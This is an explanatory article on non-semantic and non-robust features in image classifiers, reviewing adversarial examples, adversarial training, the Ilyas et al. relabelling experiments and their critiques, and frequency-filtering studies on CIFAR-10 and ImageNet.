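# Non-semantic features in image classifiers: when they are learned, how they can be extracted, and whether to use them

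## What a non-semantic feature is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". A non-semantic feature is a pattern in those pixel values that predicts the label but that people cannot perceive or do not connect with the class. A semantic feature is a property that people recognise as belonging to the class, like ears on a cat or wheels on a truck. Classifiers can base their decisions on both. Researchers disagree about where non-semantic features come from and whether a classifier that uses them is making an error.

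### Training for accuracy

Almost all current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights and a large set of images that people have labelled. The training program feeds the network a few images at a time and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower score. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the developers check accuracy on test images not used in training. Most of the research uses either CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, or ImageNet, a public collection of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes.

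The loss depends on the network's output and the correct label. It has no term for whether a person could point to the pattern behind the output. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued from this that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. A thought experiment makes the point plainer. Suppose someone shuffled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by the same fixed rule. People would see coloured static. A fully connected network, the simplest kind, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, would learn just as well as before, because neither its design nor its loss records which pixels were neighbours. (Convolutional networks, which are more usual for images, do have neighbourhoods built in and would suffer.)

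### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The first sign that networks use patterns people do not came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers found that they could make a network give an image any label they chose by changing the image too slightly for anyone to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the network labeled every altered picture an ostrich. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely separate images. This is called transfer, and it suggests that the networks have something in common that does not depend on a single training run.

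The standard way to find an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient is the list of directions in which each pixel would have to move to change the loss fastest. PGD takes a small step in those directions, recomputes the gradient and steps again. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit, it pulls the image back to the nearest point within the limit. In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the pulling back, each step is

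x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the correct label. To push an image towards a chosen wrong label, the attacker instead steps so as to lower the loss for that label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used typical settings: ten steps of 2 brightness levels each, with no pixel value allowed to end up more than 8 levels out of 255 from where it started. That was enough to succeed on 99.6% of attempts against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

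Each step of adversarial training runs PGD on the current images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as finding the weights that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change. Its best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack. That figure has risen a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in its main category classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly. On untouched images, that model reaches 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Some of that difference reflects better network designs among the ordinary models. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related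 design, the robust models in that category score 7.6 points lower on average.

### The formal definitions

Adversarial training makes a classifier resist invisible changes to images, but lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. Ilyas and colleagues argued that this happens because the training takes away something useful, which they defined precisely. They consider two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The function could measure "furriness", or it could be a weighted sum of pixel values that has no name. E stands for the average over the data, and δ for a change within the permitted limit.

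- A feature is *ρ-useful* if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0. Its value tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is *γ-robustly useful* if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0. It still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image.
- It is *useful and non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

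Ordinary training rewards the first quantity and ignores the second. Adversarial training rewards the second.

Human judgment enters these formulas only through the choice of permitted changes. Someone has to decide, for example, that 8 brightness levels is a reasonable approximation of "looks the same to us", and changing that number can move a feature from one category to another.

Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can favor the wrong class on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. For one common design, the ordinary network misclassified 2,140 images (4.3%) that a mildly adversarially trained one classified correctly. The reverse was true of 5,002 images. Across the three designs compared at that strength of adversarial training, the first share was between 4.3%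 and 5.0%. The paper attributes these errors to non-robust cues that mislead the ordinary network. But any two separately trained networks will disagree on some images, so non-robust cues probably explain a smaller share.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset simple enough to work through by hand. An example the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values for each, has 3,072 numbers. Each number is independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 3/√3072, or about 0.054, up for class +1 and down for class −1.

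The sign of a single pixel value gives the right class only about 52% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 3,072 values gives it 99.87% of the time. The shifts all point the same way and add up to 166. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, to about 55. The sum is therefore on average three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side.

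If an attacker moves every pixel value away from the image's class by twice the shift, or about 0.108, the sum ends up three standard deviations on the wrong side and accuracy falls to 0.13%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels out of 255, the shift is about one level and the attack about two, well below the 8-level limit that researchers commonly use. Under the definitions, the scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.95 without the attack and −0.95 with it.

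Tsipras and colleagues also added a robust number to each image, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.90, and the same attack only lowers it to 0.79. A classifier trained for accuracy will still rely on the sum, because the sum is 99.87% accurate and the robust number only 95%. They proved that any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on untouched images from this dataset is at most 19% accurate under the attack, however much data it trains on.

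Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so their noise cancels less than it does in the example. The arithmetic proves that a strong predictor can consist of thousands of individually invisible parts, but experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain such predictors.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers often use "non-semantic", "non-robust", "high-frequency" and "spurious" as if they meant the same thing. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the related word "shortcut" has no unified definition either. Under one definition it is any feature whose link to the label is non-causal, and under another it is any feature that is adversarially brittle. High-frequency content is the part of an image that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, such as fine texture and sharp edges. A spurious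 feature is correlated with the label in the training images but does not help make the label correct, so the correlation can fail in other images.

The worked example shows that a non-robust feature need not be high-frequency. If every pixel shifts the same way, the pattern is a faint, even change in brightness, which has the lowest possible frequency. If the shifts alternated like the squares of a chessboard, the pattern would have the highest possible frequency, and every number in the calculation would stay the same. Attacks on real networks are not always high-frequency either. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks concentrate in the high frequencies, but that attacks on ImageNet networks are in the low and middle frequencies and people still cannot see them. *A Fourier Perspective on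 Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) had already pointed out that removing fine detail from the input does not produce a robust network.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks whose internal activity had been steered to resemble recordings from the human visual cortex. These networks resist attack better than ordinary ones, and the more robust they were, the more they depended on a middle band of frequencies that people use to recognise objects (a rank correlation of 0.98). Reliance on this band does not seem to explain the robustness, because training networks to favour it directly did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so. Training them to favour low frequencies improved robustness modestly.

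High-frequency content can also be semantic. In *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), people who saw pictures without fine detail could still sort them into broad groups, but did badly at basic categories and the finer ones within them. The barring on a feather, for example, is high-frequency, and a birdwatcher can identify the species by it.

Medical imaging provides the best example of a non-semantic feature that does not depend on fine detail. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, across different hospitals and types of scan. Nobody has identified the pattern they use. According to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, radiologists do no better than chance at the task, while the networks keep some of their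 accuracy after blurring, added noise and reduced resolution. The pattern also does not seem to be specific to one hospital, since the predictions work across hospitals. It may still be non-robust, because blur and noise are not changes chosen by an attacker.

Spurious features, by contrast, can be easy to see. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training mostly made networks depend on backgrounds more, whereas it should make them depend on backgrounds less if spurious features were simply non-robust ones. All ten networks trained against one type of attack lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the backgrounds were swapped, as did six of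 the ten trained against another type. Their explanation is that an attacker can change an image only by a limited amount, and has to spread that change more thinly when a network uses the background as well as the bird. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples when the training attacks are weaker.

Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for five of the classes and slightly green for the other five, with some exceptions. The tint is spurious and as low in frequency as a pattern can be, and people would not use it to recognize a frog or a truck. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the networks did under adversarial attack, as long as the test images were tinted too. So a feature can be both non-semantic and spurious and still make a network harder to fool.

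The link between non-robust and non-semantic is closer, but it is still only a tendency. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) treats it as a side effect, because patterns that tiny changes can flip generally look like noise to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle adversarial changes also sway people's choices. But an earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images dropped to near chance after controlling for details such as which answers people could choose from. Even if adversarial changes do influence people's choices, that falls well short of recognition, since a person nudged towards "cat" may not be able to say what in the picture did it.

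### Objections to the definition

Within months, Nakkiran declined to use the formal definition, calling it vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. To build such a counterpart for a feature f, such as furriness, define f′ to equal f on every image that the data can contain and −f on every other arrangement of pixels. f′ is useful because it matches f on all real images, but it is non-robust because an attacker who can push an image just outside the set of real ones reverses it. Since every dataset satisfies the definition, learning anything about a particular dataset requires asking which functions a network would actually learn, which the definition leaves open.

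Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, later tightened the wording to count only functions that correlate with the data. They call adversarial examples that work without any such feature "adversarial bugs". The contrived twin still passes this test, since it is identical to furriness on the data, but their measurement excludes it in practice. They check whether an adversarial change also shifts the output of four other networks trained from different random starting weights, and a function that no network learns will not affect those outputs.

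Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, came at the definition from the practical side and asked what these features look like in the simplest case, a weighted sum of pixel values. For such a sum, robust usefulness splits into two parts:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × (‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ)

Here a is the list of weights and ε is the size limit on the attack. The fraction compares how far an attack of size 1 can push the sum with how much the sum varies across the data. For the pixel-sum example this gives 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, as before. Goh then split the frog and truck images from CIFAR-10 into their main directions of variation and plotted each direction by usefulness and robustness. The high-frequency directions were both less useful and less robust. No single direction stood out as useful and non-robust, so Goh had to construct such features and found two ways to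 do so.

Goh called one construction an ensemble. It sums all the directions below some threshold of robustness, each nearly useless alone, using the signs that match the label. The pixel sum described earlier is built this way, and Goh thought this construction was the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other, a containment, mixes a robust useful feature with a non-robust useless one. Suppose the robust number from the worked example, which has a usefulness of 0.90, is mixed in equal parts with a sum over 3,072 pixels of pure noise. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64. The attack can shift the noise part by six of its standard deviations, which is enough to outweigh the robust part and reverse the mixture. By the definition, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from the robust part. If the non-robust features of real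 networks were like this, they would contain no hidden signal, only ordinary visible features mixed with non-robust noise.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded the point about the definition in *Discussion and Author Responses*, which the original paper had also acknowledged in a remark, but argued that their experiments show more than the definition does. In one experiment, they pushed every image towards the next class, relabelled it as that class and trained a new classifier on the results. The new classifier did far better than chance on unmodified images. If the original network had been using containments, the push would have reversed only the useless noise. The robust part would still have belonged to the old class, so the new classifier would have learned to pair it with the wrong label and failed.

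That argument works against containments, but it leaves "non-robust feature" meaning only, in practice, whatever particular networks pick up in a particular experiment. Goh described finding a definition that separates ensembles from containments as an open problem, and in 2026 Crawford and colleagues and the biomedical study still used versions of the 2019 definition. The case for non-semantic features therefore has to rest on experiments that test when networks learn them, how researchers can extract them, and whether anyone should rely on them.

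## Extracting features with relabelled adversarial images

To find out whether photographs contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets of altered images in which, as far as possible, only such patterns matched the labels. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images. A new network that beats chance on this test must have learned patterns from the altered images that also predict the labels of ordinary ones. Every version of the experiment starts with a source network, a trained classifier whose gradients determine how each image is altered.

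### Random labels

The source network for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design with 50 layers. For each training image x, the researchers drew a class t at random and used PGD to find the altered image x′ that would

minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the source network's loss when the label is t, which is low when the network confidently answers t. The size limit ε applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 values. The limit was 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and PGD took 100 steps. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.5 alters each value by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, and people can hardly tell the altered image from the original.

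The altered image then went into the new training set with the label t. One picture of a frog might be labelled "ship" and the next "cat". Because the draw included the correct class, about one in ten frog pictures kept the label "frog" by chance, and the visible content was uninformative about the label. If the draw had excluded the correct class, a frog in the picture would have been weak evidence against the label "frog".

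To a person, the labels in the new training set look random. A network that learned only from what people can see should classify about 10% of ordinary test images correctly, but the new network classified 63.3% correctly.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They used it because adversarial training on all of ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation. The new network reached 87.9% accuracy, not far below the 96.6% that normal training gives.

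### Shifted labels

The second version differed only in replacing the random class with the next one in CIFAR-10's fixed order. Frogs were labelled "horse", horses "ship", and trucks, the last class, "airplane". The team later cited this version against Goh's containments.

| Training set | Accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on untouched Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
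| Pushed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Pushed towards the next class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracies are lower, but this test is stricter. Random labels make the visible content useless for prediction, whereas shifted labels make it predict the training labels perfectly but give the wrong class on ordinary images. For example, every training image labelled "horse" shows a frog. A network that learned this kind of pairing for every class would get almost every ordinary test image wrong and score far below the 10% expected from guessing. In terms of the definition of usefulness, the aim was a training set where non-robust features correlate positively with the label and robust features correlate negatively once the label is compared with the true classes.

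For an unmodified picture of a horse, the visible rule therefore gives "ship", while the invisible pattern gives "horse". The network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images, the shifted class for 16.2%, and another class for the remaining 40%.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control with an adversarially trained source network. Small changes barely affect such a network's output, so the altered images should contain little of the invisible pattern. The new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted class for 65.5%, for example labelling frogs as horses. Relabelling and retraining alone do not produce the correct answers seen in the main experiment, so those answers must come from the changes that the ordinary source network produced.

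Both Restricted ImageNet accuracies are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because they mostly reflect how well the networks recognise dogs. Dogs account for 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes, so a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each class supplied equally many test images. Neither altered training set favours that answer, however, because the random labels are spread evenly over the nine classes and the most common shifted label is the class after "dog".

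### Replications

The basic result has held up well. Because the original team had searched over training settings, they also used CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, to check whether they had accidentally tuned to the usual test images. The network trained on random labels scored 55% on CIFAR-10.1, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 44%. Crawford and colleagues repeated both constructions in 2026 and got 62.0% and 33.4% respectively on the usual test set. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical researchers, Goh and Nakkiran, each successfully reimplemented the shifted-label experiment, and that no replication attempt failed. The 2026 study *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the finding to medicine.

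In Nakkiran's experiments, the balance between visible and invisible evidence depended on the attack. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5, five times the original, the new network gave the true class for 33.2% of test images and the shifted class for 27.3%. With a limit of 8 brightness levels on each pixel value, it gave the true class for 23.7% and the shifted class for 40.4%. Engstrom and colleagues took the original results, 43.7% for the true class and 16.2% for the shifted class, as a measure of how much networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. By that measure, the network in Nakkiran's per-pixel version preferred robust features. In every replication, though, the true class came up far more often than the visible rule could explain.

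### Learning and transfer

If attacks transfer because networks share invisible patterns, designs that learn more from the relabelled images should be easier to fool with transferred attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label set made with the ResNet-50. Separately, they trained the same designs on ordinary images and measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The designs that scored higher after training on the shifted-label set were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks. This result held when the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network it was transferred to gave the intended wrong label, a check that Nakkiran had suggested.

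The finding is a correlation across only five designs. A design that resembles the ResNet-50 might do well on both measures because it processes images in a similar way. Nakkiran's perturbations also support the link, because they do not transfer and a new network learns almost nothing from them.

### Visible features leaking into the labels

Pushing a picture towards a class may also slightly strengthen the visible features of that class. Nakkiran gives the example of a dog pushed towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture a little bluer, and a new network could learn about planes from that tint. In that case, its success would be little evidence of features that people do not connect with the class.

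A small example from Engstrom and colleagues shows how a slight leak of robust features could, in principle, produce high accuracy. A single robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. The labels are also coded as +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the labels are random, the product of feature and label averages 0. The attack then moves each image's feature value by 0.1 towards its assigned label, which raises the average to 0.1. This correlation is very weak, but a linear classifier that fitted it would give the feature a positive weight and label every ordinary cat and dog correctly.

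The same leak is harmless when the labels are swapped. Every cat is now labelled "dog", so the average starts at −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A classifier that relied on the feature would therefore get every ordinary image wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features leak into the relabelled images. He used the ten outputs of an adversarially trained linear model, one for each CIFAR-10 class, as his robust features. Each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far an attack can move it. He checked robustness to changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on only these ten outputs for the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-label set and 6.81% after training on the shifted-label set.

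Robust features therefore do leak into the random-label set. Goh's 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%, the total for CIFAR-10, rather than the 88% he used, which is the total for Restricted ImageNet. Ten linear features recover 13.5 of the 53.3 points above the 10% expected from guessing. He called this a weak lower bound because features from a robust deep network might recover more. But he certified his features only for changes half as large as those in the dataset, so some may not be as robust as the comparison requires. The control with an adversarially trained source network suggests a similar amount of leakage. A new network trained on its random-label set classified 25.2% of ordinary images correctly, although that set should have contained few non-robust features.

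Goh found no leakage in the shifted-label set. The score of 6.81% is below chance, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted-label set partly to address leakage. The 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

### Copying one model into another

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of model distillation. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate an existing one from that network's outputs. In the relabelling experiment, the source network determines both the altered image and its label, so the new network may just be recovering what the source network had already learned.

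He supported this with experiments that use no adversarial changes. In the first, he trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and discarded the ones it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

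In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, then used it to label pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. A dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these mislabelled images reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits, or 94.5% when Wallace first adjusted the clothing images to match the digits' average brightness and contrast.

He also tested a case with no real pattern to learn. He scattered 32 points over a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. A second network, trained only on mislabelled adversarial versions of the points, gave the original label for 23 of the 32. It had partly recovered the first network's arbitrary boundary between the classes.

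Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the source network's weights, since the experiments also work when the two have different designs. They said it can copy the features that the source network uses, as they had originally claimed. If those features had been useless on new images, a network that copied them would have been useless on new images too. They suggested that Wallace's mislabelled photographs work in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels then learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on the real test set.

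They also denied that a model can be reconstructed just from a large enough set of its predictions. A limited number of points can determine a linear classifier, but deep networks are far more flexible, and an earlier attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise had failed. The labels of Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also agree with the source network, but training on them does not reproduce its ability to classify.

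The reply is convincing about usefulness. Wallace's 32 points illustrate copying well, but he tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the test images were new to both networks, so reproducing an arbitrary boundary would not have helped classify them. Wallace's mislabelled photographs keep all their visible content, so the new network could have learned from features such as green backgrounds. They show that a network can learn from wrong labels without invisible patterns, but they do not explain the shifted-label result, where the visible content leads to the wrong answer.

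Wallace was right, though, that a trained network selected all the information about the correct classes in the shifted-label set. The experiment shows that this network responds to something small, invisible and predictive on new photographs, but it cannot show that every kind of learner would find the same thing in the images.

### Rebuilding images from activations

In the remaining construction, the source network's final answer plays no part. The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. These numbers, called activations, are in effect the features that the network uses. Writing g(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces, Ilyas and colleagues created a replacement image z by choosing its pixels to

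minimise ‖g(z) − g(x)‖

The replacement keeps the correct label of x. The search starts from a different, randomly chosen training image and takes 1,000 small steps. Because the starting image is unrelated to the label, any feature that the search does not change should be useless on average. The method assumes that the search leaves other features unchanged, which the researchers could not guarantee.

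They used an ordinary source network to make a "non-robust" dataset and an adversarially trained one to make a "robust" dataset. Images in the non-robust dataset still look mostly like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong. Images in the robust dataset come to look like the images whose activations they match. The researchers then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial training.

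| Training on CIFAR-10 | Untouched images | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Normal, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Normal, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A network trained on the non-robust dataset reaches higher accuracy than one trained on the random-label set (87.68% against 63.3%). Matching all the activations from an image of a real horse probably conveys more than raising the score for "horse". But the published procedure sets no limit on how far the search may move from the starting image, and that image's visible content is unrelated to the label rather than opposed to it, so Goh's concern about leakage applies here too. The result also depends on the starting point. When the search began from random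 noise, the non-robust dataset gave only 45.60% accuracy, while the robust one still gave 84.10%.

The robust dataset attracted more attention. Standard training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. Only the images had changed, so Engstrom and colleagues concluded that no single part of standard training can be blamed for adversarial vulnerability. The network was still much less resistant than an adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt images differ from real ones. Under attack at the 0.25 limit, it kept 62.49% accuracy on rebuilt test images, compared with 48.27% on ordinary ones.

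### Later tests of the robust dataset

Ilyas and colleagues had attacked their network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with an alternative loss function, and its accuracy fell by no more than two points. But all of these attacks follow the gradient. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) added AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, some of which do not use the gradient. A small convolutional network trained on the paper's own robust dataset had 52.91% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, when each pixel value could change by up to 8 brightness levels. When the same design was trained on Ilyas and colleagues' dataset and changes were limited to a Euclidean distance of about 0.5, accuracy was 63.73% under PGD and 0.47% under AutoAttack.

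They attribute this to the networks having become extremely confident about nearly every image. The loss is almost flat around an image that such a network classifies correctly, so the gradient gives PGD no useful direction. A successful adversarial example still exists nearby, and a different kind of attack finds it.

The robustness looked like an illusion largely because Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared training with and without it. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 kept 8.24% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean limit of 0.5. With flips and crops it kept 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that the original paper reported under a weaker attack. So the robustness was small but mostly real for a network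 trained in the usual way.

Crawford and colleagues returned to the question in January 2026, using 100-step PGD with a limit on each pixel value. They compared networks trained normally on the original images, networks trained normally on a robust dataset, and adversarially trained networks.

| Largest change per pixel value | Normal training, original images | Normal training, robust dataset | Adversarial training |
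|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 5 levels | 0.7% | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

At 8 levels, robustness falls to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training itself. This test is much harder than the one Ilyas and colleagues used in 2019. A change of 8 levels in every value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, over three times the largest change they allowed. At 3 levels, where the length is about 0.65, the dataset still makes a large difference. The pattern is similar on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 12.7% at 8 levels compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

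Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that vulnerability comes partly from the model, so robust features in the data are not enough to prevent it. Crawford and colleagues disagree because they think the robust dataset also contained non-robust features. They applied their four-network check for adversarial bugs to a network trained on that dataset. At 8 levels, more than 90% of the successful attacks also noticeably shifted the other networks' outputs, which suggests that few of them were bugs. They then repeated the activation matching with the newly trained network as the source. The resulting images looked like their random starting images, as in the non-robust dataset.

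They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged. A robust feature such as the outline of a horse can consist of many smaller details that are each predictive and easy to disturb. Copying the outline into a new image copies the details too, and normal training does not favour the whole over the parts. If that is right, activation matching cannot keep the robust features while removing the non-robust ones. The finding weakens the claim that cleaning the data is enough to produce a robust classifier. It does not affect the shifted-label experiment, which used an ordinary source network and did not need purely robust images.

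### No description of the features

None of these experiments shows what the invisible pattern for "horse" looks like. They produce only altered images and an accuracy figure. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a difference that looks like noise and mixes predictive patterns with quirks of the source network. Activation matching copies a whole layer of activations at once without revealing what any individual unit responds to.

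The 43.7% accuracy also does not show how many features there are. A classifier could reach it using one broad pattern per class or thousands of faint ones. The patterns could be fine or coarse, and they could be on the animal or in the background. The organisers of the 2019 discussion asked what non-robust features are, and the most direct answer, from Goh, covered only weighted sums of pixel values.

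## Extracting features by filtering frequencies and removing pixels

Researchers can delete a range of frequencies or most of the pixels from ordinary images, instead of altering images with an attack. They then measure how well a classifier performs on what is left, which people can also look at.

### Splitting an image by frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. For each colour of a CIFAR-10 picture, it gives a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, one per wave. Researchers usually put the slowest variation at the centre of the grid, so numbers further out describe finer patterns. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split this grid at a chosen radius r:

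- low part: keep every number within distance r of the centre and set the rest to 0
- high part: keep every number beyond distance r and set the rest to 0

Reversing the transform turns each part back into an image. The low-frequency part keeps about 5% of the grid at r = 4 and about 44% at r = 12. At r = 12, the low-frequency image looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency image looks mostly black.

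The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then tested it on the low- and high-frequency parts of test images, split at r = 12. For some images, the network classified the original and the nearly black high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong. Wang (2020), in an article with the same title, reported this for about 600 of the 10,000 test images. The effect does not seem to be a response to noise in general, because far fewer images behaved this way when the researchers split them with a standard denoising method instead of by frequency.

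They also trained new networks on only one part of each training image and tested them on ordinary, unfiltered images. Guessing would give 10%.

| Radius r | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

At r = 12, one network recognises hundreds of images from the high part alone, while another, trained only on high parts, classifies full photographs no better than chance. These results are compatible because the networks were trained and tested on different kinds of images. The first was trained on ordinary images, which contain the high part along with everything else, and the 600 images are the cases where the high part was enough. The second was tested on full photographs, which contain strong low-frequency content that was absent from its training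 images. Its training images had also been rescaled to the normal pixel range after filtering, so the fine patterns were much fainter in the test photographs than in training. The second network could therefore have learned patterns that do predict the class and still have failed.

Networks trained on the low-frequency parts of images have a much easier test, because a slightly blurred photograph resembles an ordinary one. Wang, Wu and colleagues took the table as evidence that low frequencies generalise better, and gave this as the reason networks learn them first. Low frequencies probably carry more of the information, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests.

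Filtering only the test images causes the same problem in reverse. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 18.6% accurate on images that keep only their lowest frequencies (r = 5). A network trained with a penalty on sensitivity to higher frequencies reached 78.3% on the same images. The filtered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the ordinary network could not use it in that form.

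### Filtering both training and test images

Applying the same filter in training and testing is a fairer test. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* does this for ImageNet, where random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. Accuracy was above 50% with a severe high-pass filter, which removed the low frequencies, and above 30% with a severe low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour.

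No trained network was used to select what to keep in these images, so the filtered photographs must themselves contain patterns that predict the class. This makes them stronger evidence than the 600 CIFAR-10 images. It is less clear whether the patterns are non-semantic. The researchers had to amplify the filtered images before anyone could see much in them, but faint patterns can still mean something to people. A high-pass filter keeps fine outlines, so a person might recognise some of the objects after amplification.

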